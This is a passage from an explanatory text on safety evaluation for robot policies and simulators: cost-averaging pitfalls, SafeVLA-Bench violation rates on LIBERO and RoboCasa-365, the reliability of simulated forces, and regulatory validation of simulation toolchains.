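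The limit applies to an average, which can hide rare episodes with very high costs. A policy with a cost of 20 in every episode has the same average as one with a cost of 1,000 in 2% of episodes and zero in the rest. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. The first policy would always pass this test, while the second would fail about a quarter of the time and show no cost at all in about 8% of evaluations.

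Averaging over starting states hides differences between them too. The formal constraint in CRAX applies to every starting state, but the evaluation averages cost over all episodes. A policy with a cost of 5 from 90% of starting states and 150 from the other 10% averages 19.5 and passes, although it breaks the constraint from that 10%. Designers who care about severe events can instead limit the probability of exceeding a given cost, but they need enough episodes to measure that probability.

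### Successful episodes that break a safety rule

A robot can put a bowl on a plate but knock over a glass on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this on LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, a large set of kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks or their success checks. It covers 18 policies on LIBERO, with 800 episodes each, and nine on RoboCasa-365, with 900 each.

They defined eight kinds of violation, including contact forces above 200 newtons, moving an object that is not part of the task by more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt limit is off when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack. For each rule, the program computes the smallest safety margin during the episode. For the force *F*(*t*), this is

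ρ = min over *t* of (200 − *F*(*t*))

The episode breaks the rule if ρ is negative. To measure severity, Fan and colleagues divide the excess over the limit by a fixed scale (200 newtons for contact force) and cap the result at 1. A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and 400 or more scores 1. An episode's severity is that of its worst violation, and the last column of the table averages this over all episodes, counting safe ones as zero.

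| Benchmark | Policy | Success | No violation | Success with a violation | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 0.104 |
| LIBERO | GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 0.169 |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 0.174 |
| RoboCasa-365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 0.233 |
| RoboCasa-365 | π₀ | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 0.318 |

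The 15 policies with success rates above 90% on LIBERO broke a rule in 18–28% of their episodes. On RoboCasa-365, 38–56% of each policy's successful episodes contained a violation. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there but ranked sixth of nine for safety. The share of all episodes that are successful but unsafe can be misleading. π₀ had the lowest share on RoboCasa-365 because it rarely succeeded, but its violations were the most severe.

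Across 18,000 episodes, 58% of failures contained a safety violation, compared with 22% of successes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another safety benchmark for robot policies, likewise found that weaker models fail more dangerously than stronger ones.

These violations are common enough to measure with a few hundred episodes, but their number depends on the limits the designers set. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a rule every time it succeeded, so the task or the rule may be at fault. Fan and colleagues recalculated the scores with six moderate changes to the limits, and the safest policy usually stayed the same. Halving the force limit changed the policies' ranking the most.

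Force is also what simulators measure least reliably. In a typical LIBERO episode with excessive force, the force exceeded the limit for only one control step. MuJoCo computes contact forces once per physics step, which smooths out short peaks, and Fan and colleagues warn that the size of a peak depends partly on the physics engine. A different solver setting could therefore put an episode above or below the 200-newton limit even when the robot appears to move the same way. A small test on a real arm, which checked two of the eight kinds of violation, found four unsafe episodes among 26 successes. This confirms that the problem exists outside simulation, but there were too few trials to show whether the simulated rates are accurate.

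Safety labels can also be used to train a policy. Fan and colleagues collected pairs of successful episodes, one safe and one unsafe, that started from the same state, and trained π₀.₅ to prefer the safe one. The share of safe episodes on LIBERO-Spatial rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The gain is in the simulator's measure of safety, so any error in the simulated forces would also affect the training.

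### What regulators ask of a simulator

Manufacturers of automated vehicles use simulation as part of the evidence for approval. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, allows this particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a test track or a public road. The manufacturer must show that the simulation is valid for the scenario and how its results correlate with physical tests. UN Regulation No. 171, on systems that assist a driver with steering and speed, has an annex on the credibility of simulation toolchains. The annex covers numerical errors as well as comparison with physical tests.

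Comparing a simulation with physical tests checks for bias. Chance and colleagues also set a separate tolerance for the scatter between repeated runs. That scatter averages out when engineers measure a car's mean position, but it can bias the measured rate of a rare event.

Suppose a car on a test track stops on average 1 metre before a dummy pedestrian, with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. A simulator that reproduces the average but has a standard deviation of 50 centimetres would pass a comparison of averages. If the distances are normally distributed, however, the simulated car hits the dummy in about one run in 44, and the real car in about one in 30,000. A simulator with too little scatter would make the car look safer than it is. Validating a simulator for safety therefore requires comparing the spread of the results as well as their average, which takes more physical tests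 when the event is rarer.
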